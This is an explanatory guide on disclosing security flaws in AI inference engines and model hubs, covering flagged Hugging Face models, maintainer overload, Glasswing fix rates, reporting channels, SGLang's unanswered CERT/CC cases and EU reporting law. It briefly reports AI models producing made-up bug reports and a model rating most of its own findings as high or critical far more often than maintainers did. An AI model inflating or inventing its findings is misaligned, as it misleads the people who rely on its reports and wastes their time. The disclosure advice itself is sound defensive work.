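Models also pass problems on, but they have no equivalent of a package manager to record this. To study how far the problems spread, Nguyen, Le and Babar took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a database run by the security company Protect AI had flagged as of January 2026. The database covers unsafe pickle files, hidden backdoors and operations that cause harm while a model is running.

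The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They found 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories, and 3,757 of the models (22.1%) appeared at least once. To find descendants, they used the `base_model` tag, where a model's maker can name the model it was made from. They found 419 fine-tuned models descended from 136 flagged ones. They also searched Spaces, the small web applications that Hugging Face hosts, and found flagged models in 1,239 of them.

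One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had 24 fine-tuned descendants and 594 references in 449 repositories. Only four of the descendants had moved to safetensors.

To see how developers load such models, Nguyen and colleagues traced where each model's name went in the program, using 1,156 non-test Python files. None of the recurring patterns checked the model's origin or whether its file had changed. They then examined 554 places where a program loaded a flagged model and found the conditions for the reported flaw in 553. For pickle-type flaws, 272 places used a loading function that had no relevant safeguard, and 261 used one that had a safeguard but left it out or turned it off. In 48 places, developers had explicitly allowed code from the model's repository to run.

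These numbers don't show that 5,000 projects are open to attack. A project may name a model in a file without ever loading it, and the model named most often is one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The labels come from a scanner, which can be wrong. Omitting a safeguard isn't always dangerous either, because PyTorch has loaded files in its restricted mode by default since version 2.6. On the other hand, the search missed private code, models hosted elsewhere and names that a program assembles while running. The study is better evidence that nobody is checking than of how many systems an attacker could take over.

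Protect AI's database had flagged 43 of the 419 descendants, about 10%, but this isn't an infection rate, since many descendants may never have been scanned. Fine-tuning writes new weight files, so harmful code in the original model's pickle file may not carry over to the descendant's. That code can still run on the fine-tuner's computer when they load the original. Descendants usually inherit the chat template unchanged, and a hidden behaviour in the weights may survive further training.

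The finder should work out which part of the model contains the flaw before searching. If it is a bad template, they can search other models for the same text. If it is a harmful file, they can find exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If the flaw is in the weights, they have to follow the `base_model` tags to find the model's direct and indirect descendants, then test a sample of them. Model makers fill in these tags voluntarily, so some may be missing, and the finder should also search descriptions and file names for the original model's name.

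### When to stop searching

The finder should report the first confirmed flaw immediately and search other projects for it while the maintainers work on the fix. Even the eleven days Meta took would be enough to follow notes about copied code, search the main inference engines for the same mistake and read the results.

They should tell each further project as soon as they have confirmed that a version people use contains the flaw and that an outsider can reach it. Waiting for a complete list would delay repairs in the projects they have already identified. A missing CVE record is not a good reason to leave a project off the list. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found that only about 1% of more than two million discussions in AI projects contained explicit security terms, while a trained classifier judged 14% to be about security. The classifier makes mistakes,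 but a keyword search of a project's issues clearly misses many security discussions.

The search can stop when another round finds no new project with a substantial number of users, or when the first fix is about to become public. If the fix comes first, the finder should also privately warn the likely candidates they haven't had time to confirm, because attackers will soon be able to run the same search.

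The finder doesn't have to write to everyone. Each additional party adds some risk of a leak, and the makers of hundreds of small llama.cpp products can't do much until the engine has a fix. A public advisory is probably enough for them if it describes the mistake in general terms, and not only the first product found to have it.

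## Preparing a report that maintainers can handle

A finder who searches several projects for the same mistake may have dozens of flaws to report, and can easily send all the reports in one afternoon, especially if an AI model writes them. A maintainer, who in open-source projects is often unpaid, then has to read and check each report and write and release a fix. The more of this work the finder does beforehand, the more likely the flaw is to be fixed.

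### How much time maintainers have

Most people who assess reports and write fixes for open-source projects are volunteers, according to *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds security work. Their workload is growing quickly. By 29 October 2026, the CVE catalogue had gained 88,601 records for the year, 125% more than by the same date in 2025.

Reading a report takes 30 minutes to an hour before any work on a fix can start, according to a maintainer of ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, quoted in 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). That was manageable when a popular project received two or three reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at a time, according to Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, who gave both figures in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*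 (2026). At the ImageMagick maintainer's pace, reading 200 reports would take 100 to 200 hours.

When GitHub asked more than 500 maintainers of leading projects what they wanted from AI tools, 60% chose help with sorting incoming issues. This suggests that many would like to spend less time on sorting, though the question didn't measure how much time they spend on it now.

Some maintainers have changed their rules because security reports take up so much of their time. In 2025 Nick Wellnhofer, the unpaid maintainer of libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, announced that he would no longer keep embargoes. He had been spending several hours a week on security reports from outsiders, and from then on he would treat them like other bugs, making them public immediately and fixing them when there was time. Anyone who sends a confidential report to a project with such a rule is in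 effect publishing it, so a finder needs to read the project's policy first.

When maintainers receive too many reports, details can also leak by accident. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026) that their processes were "bursting at the seams". He explained that handling so many reports in private was causing more accidental leaks before fixes were ready. Some developers were also pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to get through them faster.

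### From false reports to minor ones

The best-known case of overload is curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. The project paid for vulnerability reports from April 2019 until 31 January 2026, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), a post on lead developer Daniel Stenberg's blog. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the money gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

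LWN reports that Stenberg had tried gentler measures first. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, and people answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

Since then, reports have improved and increased in number. Stenberg told CyberScoop that the number of low-quality reports had fallen considerably since March 2026 as models improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' success rate on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

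Better reports don't necessarily reduce maintainers' work. A maintainer can close an obviously invented report in minutes, but a plausible one needs careful study even if the flaw turns out to be harmless. In May 2026, Stenberg received five findings in curl that Anthropic's Mythos model had marked as confirmed. After hours of checking, one low-severity vulnerability remained (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

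Neil (2026), an open-source maintainer, suspects that many people use AI to produce contributions because GitHub activity looks good to recruiters. Ending a bounty doesn't remove that incentive to send many reports.

### How many Glasswing reports have led to a fix

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on what happens after an AI model finds a flaw. In Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, it gives selected organisations access to Mythos so that they can look for vulnerabilities in important software. The company also scans open-source projects itself and reports what it finds. The dashboard published by Anthropic (2026) gave these counts on 2 November:

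| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, with the fix released | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12.4%. They had acknowledged 71%, so most of the reports had reached someone.

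The 0.6% fix rate that Patrick Garrity calls "a staggering failure" in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) understates how often maintainers fix the flaws reported to them. Garrity divides 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, but Anthropic had never shared most of those candidates with maintainers, who therefore couldn't fix them. The figure of 217 is also too low. Cornelißen explains that it counts only findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include fixes that maintainers released without answering the report.

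Even 12.4% isn't a final success rate, because the total includes findings that Anthropic had entered in its ledger only two days earlier. An earlier snapshot has the same problem. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them (14.2%), according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said the number was low because many reports were still new, it was probably missing some patches released without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that had already been patched.

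The accuracy figures also need careful reading. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. The confirmed findings can include flaws that someone else has already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix, and maintainers still have to spend time reading those reports.

The results at curl were quite different. VulnCheck reports that the project had published 34 reports from OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic sends findings to projects that sign up. The maintainers had assessed 25 of them, rejecting 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirming six as low severity. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has an interest in the subject. curl is also an old, heavily examined program in which real flaws are rare, which may explain some of the rejections, but the main difference is probably that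 nobody had to review these reports before they went out. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes them as unreviewed and written by the model.

By 2 November Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, and another 1,862 had gone through an outside firm. Anthropic thus left projects to check almost two thirds of its reports themselves.

### What llama.cpp and vLLM ask for

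llama.cpp sets stricter conditions for reporting a flaw than many projects do. Its volunteer maintainers require a working demonstration, refuse reports written entirely by AI, and may close any report that breaks either rule. In the project's policy, they also ask finders for at least 90 days to work on a fix. Near the top, they ask collaborators to help review private reports, a fairly clear sign that the project has too few people doing this.

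vLLM, which has a small security team for this work, also takes an interest in flaws that llama.cpp's maintainers exclude, such as the 2025 bug that merely stalled the server. A finder who discovers the same weakness in both engines should therefore prepare two different reports. The one for vLLM can go to the security team, and the one for llama.cpp may have to show that the flaw does more than stop the server.

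The ban on reports written entirely by AI is hard to enforce, as Stenberg's experience with his form suggests. It also excludes some correct reports that would help maintainers, such as those in which a model finds a real memory error and describes it well.

But there is a good reason for the rule. Robinson told Axios that many people now submitting reports can't answer maintainers' follow-up questions because they don't understand the flaw. If the reporter doesn't know whether the crash depends on a particular compiler, the maintainer has to find out alone. The requirement for a working proof is easier to apply fairly, since the maintainer can run the script and see what happens. A project that has to choose between the two rules should keep the proof requirement and ask for a named person who will answer questions.

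A finder's disclosure period may also be shorter than the one a project requests. Anthropic, for example, has cut its period from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Finders with a shorter period should say so in their first message.

### What to do before sending anything

The finder should first reproduce the flaw on a clean installation of the current release and record the version, settings and exact steps. For an inference engine, the finder should also record the model file and hardware, since an error may appear only with one type of model or graphics card. The finder should then repeat the steps using only the written report, to catch missing details that a maintainer would otherwise have to ask about.

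Duplicate reports are now common because several teams are pointing similar models at the same code. VulnCheck counted two findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger on 8 September and 1,670 on 2 November. Garrity attributes the increase to delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report it first. The increase may partly reflect a change in how Anthropic keeps its records, but his point about delay still holds. A finder should search the project's issues, advisories and recent changes shortly before sending the report, not just when they first notice the flaw.

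One finder's reports can also overlap. Trail of Bits, a security company that audits open-source projects with the help of AI, publishes a list of bugs it has reported. More than a dozen of its vLLM entries are variations on one mistake, which lets a client send a small image or video with settings that make the server build an enormous amount of data from it. The entries concern different model families, such as InternVL, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-OCR, and each may need its own fix. But a maintainer can understand them much faster as a group, and might prefer one general limit to a dozen small ones.

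Ranking findings honestly is hard because people want their own discoveries to be important. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while the maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories. If nearly every finding is rated urgent, maintainers can't use the ratings to decide what to read first. A finder can avoid much of the disagreement over severity by stating the facts behind the rating. For a flaw in a model server, these are who can reach it, whether they need a password, whether the affected feature is on by default, and what an attacker gains.

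A fix is the most useful thing to attach. A maintainer of Netty, a Java library for network programs, said that the bottleneck is now fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them, and that fixing them depends entirely on maintainers' limited time. Stanley agreed with another participant on the same mailing list that people who publish a flaw should at least use their AI to include a possible patch.

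An untested patch can make things worse, however. Neil already receives many reports with AI-written fixes attached, and doesn't say that they make the work easier. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed AI-written patches that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, and would have rejected many of them. Models have improved since that study, but passing the tests only shows that the program does what the tests check. A patch also has to suit the rest of the code, and the maintainers will have to look after it for years.

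A finder who includes a patch should run the project's full test suite, add a test that fails without the patch and passes with it, and keep the change as small as possible. Someone who understands the code should read the patch before the finder sends it. Some maintainers prefer to write their own fix, so it is worth asking them before spending a week on a patch.

Someone who has found many flaws should agree with the maintainers on how quickly to report them. In the first message, the finder can reasonably give the total number, describe the two or three worst flaws in full, and ask how many more the project can take each month. The maintainers then know how many reports to expect without having to handle them all at once. If they ask for the whole list, as some do, the finder can send it.

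### Two programmes that do the checking first

GitHub and Microsoft tried most of this in a pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six projects. One of Microsoft's models did the first scan, and GitHub's security team then removed duplicates. Before the maintainers heard about any of the problems, seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that each remaining one was real and worked out a solution, spending about two days on each project.

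The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. None is an inference engine, though AutoGPT and FastMCP are tools for building AI applications. 商傳媒 reports that by 15 November 2026 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and that 14 of the fixes had appeared in an official release.

The pilot's fix rate of 56% isn't directly comparable to Glasswing's 12.4%, because Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched only when the maintainers have created and released a fix. By that measure, the pilot's rate is 14% (14 of 99), only slightly higher than Glasswing's. The maintainers' quick response is still encouraging, since writing the fix is usually the hard part and releases tend to follow a schedule. But the pilot covered only six willing projects, all already receiving support from a GitHub security fund, so it can't show how the method would work with hundreds.

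OpenAI announced a larger programme with Trail of Bits in June 2026. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how each collaboration begins by asking the maintainers what they need, which may be help with checking reports, writing patches or improving automatic tests. Engineers reproduce every finding, check it against the project's documentation on what counts as a threat, remove duplicates and reassess the severity. They then write patches in the way the maintainers prefer, and the maintainers decide which ones to accept and how to disclose the flaws. Early participants included curl, Python and the Go programming language. The projects also get access to OpenAI's paid products and tools for sorting future reports themselves.

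Trail of Bits' running totals cover 70 codebases, including vLLM's. Of the 2,036 potential bugs it had reported, projects had merged fixes for 466 (23%), and fixes for another 213 were awaiting a decision. It listed the remaining 1,357 as reported or confirmed. The 23% again uses a looser measure than Anthropic's, since a merged fix may not be in a release yet. But the total also includes closed reports, some of which may need no fix, which would lower the percentage.

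Reviewing every finding before reporting it means that maintainers learn about flaws later. In May Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious vulnerabilities that it hadn't yet reported. No maintainer could start on those, and nothing prevented an attacker with a similar model from finding them. Anthropic created OSS Scanner partly to avoid this delay, and sends the unchecked reports only to projects that ask for them. That seems fair, since maintainers know best whether they would rather have an unchecked warning now or a checked one later. They can also change their minds about how they want to receive reports, as curl did on 26 October, when it began telling people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public.

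### A queue of 40 reports a month

A made-up example shows how much difference each kind of help makes. Suppose the maintainers of an inference engine receive 40 reports each month and have 60 hours to handle them. Each report takes five hours, one to understand it and four to fix the flaw, test the change and release it. For simplicity, a false report also takes five hours, because proving that nothing is wrong can be slow. The maintainers can handle 12 reports a month, so the backlog grows by 28 each month.

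The maintainers get through 36 reports in 90 days, and the backlog passes that number in the sixth week. If they work in order of arrival, they won't open any report that arrives after that until its 90 days are over. After six months, 168 reports are waiting, enough for 14 months of work.

Finders could filter out half the reports as false or duplicate before sending them. They could instead attach a good patch to every report, which would cut the maintainers' work from five hours to three. Or a sponsor could pay someone to work on reports for 30 hours a month, roughly one day a week.

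| Help | Reports arriving per month | Reports handled per month | Change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 12 | +28 |
| Filtering | 20 | 12 | +8 |
| Supplied patches | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| Paid help | 40 | 18 | +22 |
| Filtering and patches | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| All three | 20 | 30 | −10 |

With these numbers, filtering slows the backlog's growth the most, but no single measure stops it. Filtering and patches together hold the backlog steady. With all three measures, the backlog shrinks, but the maintainers need another 17 months to clear the 168 reports that have piled up.

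The benefit of patches depends heavily on their quality. If the maintainers reject half of them, and spend an hour on each rejected patch before writing their own, the average report takes four and a half hours instead of three. They would then handle 13 reports a month, barely more than without patches.

Paid help is the only one of the three that finders can't supply by preparing better reports, although a company that sends hundreds of reports can afford to pay for some of the work they cause. GitHub has already added $5.5 million in credits and funding to its security fund, according to *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, and the fund's new partners include Open WebUI, a popular chat interface for local models. But computing credits don't provide people to review patches, and a new reviewer needs time to learn the code and earn enough trust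 to see private reports.

Even in the best case the queue is long, so the order in which maintainers read the reports matters a lot. Suppose five of the 168 waiting reports describe ways for an outsider to take over the server. They could go unread for months if their titles and severity ratings look like all the others, but maintainers can deal with them in about two weeks if the finder has ranked the reports honestly and put these five first.

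## Choosing where to report, and what to do when nobody answers

Finders should normally report a flaw to whoever can release the fix, usually the maintainers of one engine or library. They may need another channel if the maintainers don't answer or the flaw affects several projects.

| Channel | What it accepts | Who hears about the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A project's private form | Flaws in that project's code, within its stated scope | The maintainers, who may warn others |
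| An AI developer's security or safety inbox | Flaws in the developer's own models and products | The developer's staff |
| A bounty programme | Flaws listed in its rules, often in one company's products | Usually that company; Mozilla's 0DIN covers any AI system and contacts the affected vendors |
| A numbering authority, such as VulnCheck | Vulnerabilities within its assigned scope | The public, through a CVE record |
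| A coordinator, such as CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in anyone's product | The affected vendors, then the public |

Some projects share reports more widely than others. For flaws of moderate or higher severity, vLLM's security team may email certain companies that ship or use vLLM a few days before releasing the fix. A report to vLLM can therefore reach some large operators, but if SGLang's code has the same mistake, the finder still has to report it to SGLang.

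An AI developer is a good contact for flaws in things it made, such as an official chat template, but a poor one for a llama.cpp bug that someone noticed while running Qwen, because Alibaba, Qwen's developer, can't release a new version of llama.cpp. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

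Bounties for open-source flaws have become less attractive. The pseudonymous finder theluckystrike writes in a public log, *Security Research Ops*, that HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty is paused and that its reward for a critical flaw had dropped from $9,250 to $2,257. The finder blames the flood of AI-assisted reports.

Numbering authorities can record a flaw after maintainers have closed the report, as VulnCheck did for ten llama.cpp flaws, but they don't fix it. They don't always wait for a fix before publishing. According to OSV's *sgl-project SGLang Cache data_hash denial of service* (2026), the authority VulDB published a record in June, when attack code was already public and the proposed repair had not yet been accepted. The risk in that case was low because an attacker needed access to the machine and could only disrupt the service.

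CERT/CC does the most for a finder. It contacts the makers, can assign CVE numbers and publishes a note at the end. Finders don't have to wait for an answer through the project's own form before writing to CERT/CC. If they have found the same flaw in several projects, or the project has a history of not answering, they should write to CERT/CC on the day they file their private reports.

### Twelve reporting systems

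Many people who find flaws in AI systems don't know about these channels. For their FLARE-AI proposal, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the AI researchers they talked to had never heard of OpenAI's or Anthropic's reporting channels, and the researchers were even less familiar with coordinators such as CERT/CC.

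Of the 12 systems, only Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database accept anonymous reports. Nine offer a way to make the report public, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations. The last figure probably overstates how many coordinate in practice, since it includes the security forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and an organisation can have a process for sharing reports without using it.

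The forms also differ greatly in length. Some fields appear only after certain answers, so several forms have a range.

| Form | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's form, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | 15 | 53 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

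A form short enough not to put people off can leave out details the recipient needs. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need to know the model's version and how the finder reached it, for example through a website or inside another product. For a flaw in an inference engine, the maintainers also need the engine's version and settings.

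Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to. Recipients called this information critical for deciding what to handle first, so a finder should include it in every report.

### One report for many recipients

With FLARE-AI, a finder fills in one form and can send the result to many organisations. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the finder to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions come next.

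The finder then gets a file that both people and software can read. The finder can download it without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server, or have the system send it to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, agencies, databases and coordinators. If the report names a model, the system adds that model's developer and other relevant recipients to the list.

The idea goes back to a 2025 paper with 34 authors. As Longpre and Appel explain in their summary, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar ones, but researchers tend to tell one company or nobody. The paper therefore proposed a standard report, legal protection for researchers, bounties for a wider range of flaws and a central Disclosure Coordination Center. The Center would pass each report to everyone who could help, including model hubs and the makers of applications.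 For sensitive flaws, it would also set the publication date and handle requests for more time.

FLARE-AI provides the standard report and delivers it, but leaves the finder and recipients to negotiate dates. There is little evidence yet of how well it works. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed problems such as missing "unknown" options. The designers leave it to future research to determine whether finders report more flaws this way or recipients handle them faster.

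The FLARE-AI paper also leaves flaws in the AI supply chain to later work, such as those involving fine-tuned models, shared training data and dependence on other companies' interfaces. This is a serious gap for open-weight models. Suppose a finder reports SGLang's template flaw and names the Qwen model they used to demonstrate it. FLARE-AI would add Alibaba as a recipient, but Alibaba can't repair SGLang, and FLARE-AI has no list of the products that include SGLang. The system looks much more useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models than for a bug in an engine. A finder with such a bug could still use it to write the report and send it to CERT/CC, but would have to work out the other recipients alone.

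### Five notes about SGLang

Sending their reports another way would probably not have helped the people who found flaws in SGLang in 2026. Between March and July, CERT/CC published five notes on the engine, covering 14 vulnerabilities and crediting five finders. Each time, the maintainers had not replied to CERT/CC before the note was published.

Orca Security's timeline of the first case shows how much a coordinator can try. Igor Stepansky, who found the flaws, filed a private report on GitHub on 4 February and wrote to CERT/CC the same day. CERT/CC opened a case five days later, invited the maintainers to join it, and contacted them directly on 17 February. By 23 February it had assigned two CVE numbers and was planning to ask CISA for help. On 2 March Christopher Cullen of CERT/CC finished a proposed patch, which went to the maintainers the next day in a second private report, but they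 never answered.

CERT/CC had confirmed 26 March as the publication date, but Orca and CERT/CC published about two weeks earlier. Orca doesn't explain the change. Another finder, Antiproof, had independently discovered one of the same flaws. It reported that flaw and three others to SGLang's maintainers on 10 March, the day before Orca's article appeared. When a project doesn't answer, people who report only to the project can't know that someone else has already found the same flaw, but a coordinator who receives both reports can tell them.

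| CERT/CC's note | Vulnerabilities | What happened to the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Three, from opening untrusted data with pickle | Version 0.5.10, which CERT/CC added to its note on 7 April |
| 20 April | One, in the handling of chat templates | Merged on 29 April, released in version 0.5.11 |
| 18 May | Three, two of which let outsiders run code | ReleaseAlert lists one as affecting versions up to 0.5.12 |
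| 16 July | One, again involving pickle | No patch at publication, but work on replacing pickle had begun |
| 30 July | Six, including theft of keys and model weights | Wiz later listed five as still unfixed |

The entry for May comes from ReleaseAlert's *CVE History* and the one for 30 July from Wiz's vulnerability database. CERT/CC recorded notifying the project of the May flaws on 2 April, 46 days before publication. Antiproof's own report was 69 days old by then.

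### What the project did

Most of what can be learned about SGLang's side of the story comes from its code. By 19 March, a week after the first note, a contributor had proposed a change covering all three pickle flaws, according to the discussion on SGLang (2026). Another contributor thanked them and suggested warning against pickle in the project's contributor guide, and the warning was added.

The template flaw followed the same pattern, with a fix merged nine days after CERT/CC's note. In both cases, private messages had got no reply, but a repair followed within weeks of publication. One explanation is that very few people can see a private report on GitHub, while anyone can respond to a public one. Wiz describes the template fix as a community contribution, which fits this explanation, though a maintainer still had to accept it.

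Work on the later flaws went more slowly. According to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), the maintainers had started replacing pickle with the safer format msgpack by mid-July. But SGLang still used pickle unless users changed a setting.

Version 1.0 came out on 4 December. Park's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), a Korean guide to the release, explains that administrative functions such as loading new weights now require a separate key. This should keep strangers from reaching at least two of the flaws in the 30 July note. However, the release omitted two security fixes that the team had listed among the changes in 1.0. One of them stops the server from following links to private network addresses in image and video requests. It appears to address another of the July flaws, so four months after CERT/CC's note,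 users who installed the newest release still lacked that fix.

Nobody at SGLang seems to have had the job of answering security reports. Ecosyste.ms's index of code repositories listed no security policy for the project in 2026, whereas vLLM has a named team and a written procedure. SGLang has plenty of programmers, with more than 2,300 contributors by Park's count, and it runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Park also reports that the team said it had put development speed ahead of stable interfaces.

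The team does work with outsiders on some security problems. In October 2026 an SGLang bug exposed stored data from one request to another on Cloudflare's service. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) describes a fix developed with the project. Cloudflare runs SGLang on a large scale, and in November it helped launch a consortium to support the project, alongside Nvidia, AMD, Google, Meta and others. A finder without connections to the project may do better by asking one of these companies for an introduction than by sending another message through the same form.

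More flaws have appeared since. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) describes a critical one, published on 16 October, that let remote attackers run code on versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22. On 8 November an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to get into the servers of NEAR AI, which hosts open models. According to NEAR AI (2026), the intruder downloaded account details of about 100 users and could have watched requests on one server as it processed them, including some in a confidential mode.

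NEAR AI repaired the engine on all its servers and reported the flaw to the project. It hasn't said which flaw, so there is no basis for blaming the breach on CERT/CC's decision to publish. But the repair shows that a capable operator doesn't have to wait for an official release.

### Publishing without a patch

After weeks of silence, the finder has to choose between leaving users unaware of the danger and publishing, which also informs attackers. SGLang's history supports publishing fairly well, because fixes quickly followed the first two notes, and operators could protect themselves in the meantime by closing the affected connections to outsiders. The argument is weaker when operators have no such precaution, or when the maintainers are replying and making progress.

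On 15 May 2026, a researcher posted six flaws in llama.cpp's model file reader to oss-security, a public mailing list. None had a CVE number, and Tech Times' *llama.cpp GGUF Parser Flaws* points out that scanners would therefore miss them. The researcher could have requested the numbers from a numbering authority before posting. A flaw in LMCache, the add-on that stores intermediate results, also became public before a patch, in October 2026.

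Even a CVE number isn't enough if its record is vague. The CVE Program's record for SGLang's template flaw lists the affected version as "8f3097e", which identifies one state of the code rather than a release. Operators know their release number, such as 0.5.9, and need to be able to check in the record whether that release is affected.

The advice also has to be specific. In its note of 30 July, CERT/CC gave one list of precautions for six quite different flaws: restrict network access, separate the server from other systems, turn off pickle and disable unused functions. One flaw lets an outsider copy the model's weights if the operator has set no keys. Another reveals keys if the operator has set only the administrator's key, so an operator who responds to the first flaw by setting just that key would be exposed to the second. Operators seem to need both kinds of key, but they would have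 to work this out from the descriptions of the flaws.

A coordinator's note can also get default settings wrong. According to CERT/CC's May note, SGLang's media scheduler accepts connections from any network by default. According to Antiproof, the code accepts connections only from the local machine by default, but every example in SGLang's installation guide opens the scheduler to all networks. Operators can check their own setup against Antiproof's account. Finders should therefore ask to read the coordinator's draft.

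When no official fix exists, a temporary patch is more useful to operators than a demonstration of the attack. Cullen's patch made one of SGLang's components accept connections only from the same machine, which stopped remote attacks on that component, and began moving its messages from pickle to msgpack. Orca explained clearly that moving to msgpack alone would not have been enough, because the program fell back on pickle whenever it couldn't read a message. Orca also printed the core of its attack code, which was a mistake while no official patch was available, even if a skilled attacker could have written the code fairly easily.

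### An escalation ladder

The finder should plan the next steps before sending the first report. The intervals here are suggestions based largely on what Orca and CERT/CC did.

| Days after the first report | If nobody has replied |
|---|---|
| 0 | File the private report. Write to CERT/CC as well if several projects are affected or this one has ignored earlier reports |
| 7 | Write directly to people who recently changed the faulty code. Ask publicly for a security contact, without mentioning the flaw |
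| 14 | Bring in CERT/CC if it isn't yet involved, and ask it to contact the maintainers |
| 21 | Ask a company that funds or relies on the project for an introduction. Request a CVE number |
| 30 | Add a tested patch to the private report, with a draft advisory and the planned publication date |
| The disclosure deadline | Publish the advisory and the precautions |

A week without a reply is weak evidence that a report is being ignored, because a volunteer may have been away. Theluckystrike's log lists five private reports as stalled after only three to eight days, one of them about llama.cpp's file reader. After two weeks, another message through the same form is unlikely to help, and the finder should try other people.

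The finder should at first ask the supporting company only for the name of someone who can handle a security report. Giving the company the details would let it protect its own servers before others could protect theirs, and would add another possible source of leaks.

If attackers are already using the flaw, the finder should take all these steps within a few days. Secrecy then mainly keeps the information from operators, who may be able to block the attack with a firewall.

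The advisory should say which releases and settings are affected, how operators can check their own servers, what an attacker could gain, and which precautions work against each flaw. It should also say that the maintainers haven't replied and that there is no official fix. The finder can leave out the attack code and any detail that only an attacker would need. If someone has written a temporary patch, the finder should publish it and describe what it doesn't cover.

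Someone also has to update the advisory when a fix appears. CERT/CC did this for its March note, but it last revised its April note on 27 April. That note still lists the template flaw as unpatched, although SGLang's maintainers merged a patch on 29 April.

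## Checking the legal duties and protections

An intruder got into NEAR AI's servers through a flaw in SGLang. Once attackers are using a flaw, a company that ships the affected software may have to tell a government agency within a day, so the finder and the maintainers no longer decide alone who hears about it. Finders rarely have such a duty themselves, but their report can start the deadline for a recipient who does. They should therefore check which laws apply to each recipient before sending it.

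### The European Union's clocks

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU, including products from manufacturers based elsewhere. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain flaws since 11 September 2026.

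The reporting duty covers "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, meaning those that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used on a system without the owner's permission. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the CRA*, manufacturers don't have to report a flaw that a researcher found in good faith and no attacker has used, even if there is no patch. Manufacturers may learn of an attack from a customer, their own monitoring, a published report or the finder. Finders should therefore say whether they have evidence of attacks, and attach any they have.

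A manufacturer probably has a little time to check such a report before the reporting period begins. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Commission, in its July guidance, interprets "becoming aware" in line with the EU's guidelines on personal data breaches. Under those guidelines, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred.

The manufacturer must then submit three reports. The August 2026 edition of *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes what they must contain.

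| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
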